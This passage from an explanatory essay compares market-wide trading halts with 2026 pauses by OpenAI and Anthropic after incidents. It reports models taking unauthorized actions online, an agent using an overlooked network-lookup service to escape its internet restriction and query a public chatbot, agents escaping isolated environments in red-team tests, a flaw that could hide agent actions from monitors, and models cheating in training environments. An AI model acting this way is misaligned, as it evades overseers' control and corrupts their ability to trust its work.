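Researchers disagree about the results. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that market makers lost considerably more to better-informed or faster traders after the switch, as the theory predicts. An earlier version of the paper concluded that trading became more expensive overall. The later version draws a more cautious conclusion, because other parts of the cost fell and offset some of the increase. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong for comparison and reported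 narrower spreads, steadier prices and more trading. However, Citadel Securities profits from continuous trading, and the switch came during the pandemic crash, when any comparison between two markets is less reliable.

Both studies found that trading volume rose. Citadel Securities counts this as a benefit, while Indriawan and colleagues attribute it mostly to latency arbitrage. If races can make up a fifth of volume, higher volume alone does not show that investors are better off. Taiwan's auctions lasted five seconds, compared with a tenth of a second in the original proposal, so investors waited much longer to trade than the proposal would require. The case is better evidence that a slower market can return to the common practice than that short auctions fail.

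When European rules restricted dark trading, in which venues hide offers until a trade happens, some of that trading moved to auctions lasting less than a second. Zhang and Ibikunle (2021) found in *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* that these auctions reduced market makers' losses to better-informed traders, but not by enough to offset the harm the restrictions did to trading in general.

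### Trading halts after the crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Regulators found that an automated programme had been selling about $4 billion of index futures without regard to price or time. As buyers withdrew, a few shares briefly traded at a cent and others at $100,000.

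By June the SEC had approved rules requiring every exchange to stop trading a large company's share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 a more refined system began to replace this one. It bars trades outside a band around the share's recent average price, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses on all exchanges, and the listing exchange then restarts it with an auction. The SEC made the system permanent in 2019.

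An exchange that paused alone would have sent its customers to the others. Because the halt applies to all exchanges, none loses business by obeying it. The rule still leaves trading to the software, which resumes after people have had five minutes to review what it did. Halting trading can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 halts, and market makers struggled to price funds holding shares that could not trade.

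Budish, Cramton and Shim told the American futures regulator in a letter that auctions would also make small crashes less likely, because market makers would offer more shares at each price. Regulators could impose auctions on every exchange, as they did the halts, and the fear of being copied would no longer matter. But the crash alarmed everybody in a single afternoon, as England's exam results did, while the race costs investors 50p at a time and they never notice. In a 2014 speech Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said she was "wary of prescriptive regulation" that tries to identify an optimal trading speed, and preferred that exchanges find solutions themselves.

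## AI companies that paused their own systems in 2026

No rule stops every AI developer at once, as American trading halts stop every stock exchange, so a developer that wants to pause has to do so while its rivals continue. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes closely with OpenAI, decided it could no longer promise to pause alone. Within six months it had paused some of its own training anyway, and so had OpenAI.

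### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic first published its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk in September 2023. The version that applied until February, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described them as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would temporarily pause training if its progress outstripped its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research institute GovAI, that the old policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each required.

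The new version took effect on 24 February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what several developers do, and that if one paused while the others trained without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

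The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will not commit to the industry list on its own. An appendix preserves part of the old pledge:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
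- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

The threshold is high. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

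Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone would be futile or even harmful. It says little about lost money, although a company that lost its customers would presumably also lose its influence on safety. The argument is strongest for dangers that any developer could cause, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. If a rival releases such a model a month later, the pause has delayed the danger by only a month. The argument is much weaker for harm that a company's own systems do during its own tests, because stopping the tests stops that harm whatever other companies do.

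The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Anthropic says it always meant the policy to change as it learned more. The appendix on competitors remained in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, three weeks before the company disclosed that its models had misbehaved.

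### What stopped, and for how long

In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that models from both companies had broken into outside computer systems, or taken other unauthorized actions online, during cybersecurity tests. Both companies then stopped some of their own work, mostly reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. OpenAI also stopped some inference, which means running a trained model.

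| Company and period | What stopped | For how long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Frontier models that could run code or reach the internet on research computers | Partly restored "fairly quickly"; some Astra work still stopped on 18 August | Each project once it met new security rules |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Training under stricter controls |
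| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same run |
| OpenAI, September | The training run in which an agent got online | Permanently | Nothing |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until 1 October | Training and internal use, with training cut off from the internet |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | A month at most | Evaluations under new rules for testers |
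| Anthropic, August | Its own cyber evaluations | "Briefly" | Evaluations with live monitoring |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning, but not all environments |

Taking tools away from a working model is a rollback of its authority, but halting a training run strictly is not, because nobody has yet given that model any work. OpenAI uses coding agents internally, and in September it stopped its most capable models from using almost any tools. Meanwhile, people or weaker models had to do those models' work, or it had to wait.

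### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI slowed down in August because of the July incident and because it suspected that Astra, an unreleased model, could carry out serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety rules required. OpenAI announced the two-week training pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Other research and work on customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune (2026).

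Many Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure computers at that point, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also noted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the largest run had restarted but some smaller experimental runs had not. It also confirmed that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient and, as Agence France-Presse reported, began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September. That was less than four weeks after the company said it was slowing down. Because OpenAI had not announced a release date, outsiders cannot tell how late the release was.

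### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post as a training exercise. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent found that the service that looks up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France, it sent 18 more, most containing clues from the exercise.

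The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. A company can have the authority to switch a system off and still lose hours because nobody knows who should make the decision.

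OpenAI abandoned that run and then paused the rest, including evaluations and tool use, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept working. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts eleven days from the incident to the restart on 1 October. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted as little as six days.

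During the pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to attack its research systems. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI itself decided to restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

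One restriction outlasted the pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains how the company now trains and tests its most advanced models offline. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not say what those safeguards would be. Like the wartime controls Higgs described, which outlived the war, this limit has outlived the incident that prompted it. It also has no end date, but OpenAI imposed it on itself and can lift it at any time.

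On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI was also shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do. Shelving a nearly finished model is more expensive than pausing a training run, because the company gives up income it was about to earn instead of delaying future income, though OpenAI still had the earlier Astra to sell.

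### Anthropic's quieter pause

On 14 August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios expected the two companies' release schedules to diverge as a result (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been pausing work too.

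Nolan (2026) summarised this in *Fortune* as a pause in training unreleased models. Anthropic's own account is narrower. It says the company stopped training in the riskier environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) until it had built software to block attempts to escape. Some of these environments were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also describes the halt as partial. The outside cyber evaluations resumed after Anthropic asked every tester to seal off its test systems, state what each exercise allowed, and monitor the model continuously.

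Anthropic had already slowed down in the spring, before any of the incidents. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than a tenth of those in use for faults such as tasks that a model could solve only by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Most teams had returned to their old work by early summer. Several later accounts, including the Chinese one, present these measures as a response to the summer's incidents, which makes the August pause look larger than it was.

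The April freeze is the better example of a voluntary slowdown because no scandal forced it. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason for it, since faulty environments teach a model to cheat, which makes it a worse product. In February, Anthropic had noticed cheating in Mythos Preview, one of its Claude models, and discarded three days of training to get rid of it.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it has published no figure. It does say that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Unlike a two-week pause, the monitoring puts OpenAI at a continuing disadvantage against rivals that do without it. Anthropic has also expanded its monitoring, so at least those two companies share some of the burden.

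Public evidence shows no damage to the companies' income, but all of it is unaudited. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. A 75% rise in under seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two reports may have measured different things. Bloomberg reported the same day, four days after OpenAI announced the wider pause, that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. That valuation was only an asking price. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, so a spring with few new features had not driven its customers away.

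A rough, original calculation suggests why short pauses barely show in revenue figures. OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly rose from just over $20 billion in 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026. If it doubles every eight months, a delay that puts the whole company two weeks behind leaves revenue about 4 per cent lower than it would have been, or $1.6 billion a year at the August rate. A two-month delay leaves it 16 per cent lower, and a six-month delay 40 per cent lower. The actual pauses should have reduced revenue by less than 4 per cent, since they covered only part of the company's work and customers kept their access. The calculation leaves out customers who switch permanently to a rival, and that loss would also grow with the length of the pause.

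### Whether rivals used the gap

Rivals kept releasing models. According to 9to5Mac, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Reuters reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, during OpenAI's second pause. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra level with Anthropic's best model on 7 September, but by the end of the month Opus 5.5 scored five points more than Astra had.

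This does not show that anyone exploited the pauses. Opus 5.5 came out three days before OpenAI announced the wider pause, and companies train and test a model for months before releasing it. If OpenAI lost ground in September, the effect would appear in the models that it and its rivals release in the following months. Measuring it would require separating the effect of a few weeks' delay from everything else that makes one model better than another.

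The summer pause is also a poor test of what happens to a company that stops alone, because Anthropic stopped some of its training in the same weeks. The two companies had not agreed to do this together, but they had similar accidents at about the same time and drew similar conclusions. On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had also held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. For a few weeks, many of the leading AI companies were pausing or delaying some of their work, which made restraint easier for each of them.

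### Calls to slow down together

Over the summer, some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. Anthropic endorsed the idea on 31 August and distinguished two kinds of pacing. Within a company, pacing means putting safety before speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it requires arrangements that governments and companies make together and that others can check. Anthropic asked for a mechanism that would be "lawful, verifiable, effective". "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, since rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking it. In a later account of the incidents, Anthropic added another reason for coordination, admitting that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

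On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination on pace within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with it and promised to bring in outside evaluators too.

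Rivals quickly matched the step that burdens them least. It may still be the most useful one, because outsiders currently have almost no way to check whether a company has paused. The public learned of Anthropic's August pause only when Anthropic disclosed it, and a company could just as easily claim a pause that never happened. Evaluators with access to a company's training records could check such claims, and could also detect the cheating that undermines joint restraint in the layoff game.

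Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's own delay as evidence that companies already hold models back when they need to. The events of the summer partly support him. But every company that paused did so after its own systems had failed or alarmed it, and a company has good reasons of its own to stop a system that attacks strangers' computers. His argument does not cover a model that works well for its owner but harms everyone else.

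Donald Trump objected to the idea of limiting AI. Axios reported in mid-September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and CBS News later quoted him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology executives, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord that the Associated Press described as the companies' promise to police themselves. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. None of these measures limits how fast a company may train. Two days after the signing, OpenAI restarted its training on its own schedule.

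### How far the pauses can be generalised

On an optimistic reading, companies can pause alone without serious commercial harm. OpenAI paused twice in three months, gave up a planned release, and was still able to ask investors for a far higher valuation than in March. Anthropic froze part of its training process for a month in a spring of rapid growth. If the fear of rivals were as strong as Anthropic's policy implies, neither company would have paused, and OpenAI would certainly not have done so again after seeing what it lost the first time.

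A more cautious reading is that a company can afford such pauses only when they are short and partial and it is in the lead. The evidence for the first two conditions is good. Every full stop ended within weeks, and customers kept the products they were paying for. The longest pause covered a set of risky training environments that Anthropic wanted to repair anyway. A pause over a known fault can also end once the company fixes it, as OpenAI did in September. A pause that has to last until researchers know how to make models reliably safe has no such clear end, and by the calculation above, six months of it could cost a company two fifths of its revenue. OpenAI has left room for more temporary pauses, but neither company has offered to pause for that long alone.

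It is less clear whether a company must also be in the lead to pause. Anthropic's appendix rests on the assumption that it must, and OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest-ranked models when they paused. But Meta delayed its model while trailing them. How long it waited and what it lost are unknown, and a trailing company may give up less by waiting because fewer customers depend on its newest model. No company has yet tried the hardest case, a long pause while its rivals are close behind and have had no accidents of their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August that he wanted to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", so he evidently did not expect a pause at OpenAI to stop others from building such models.
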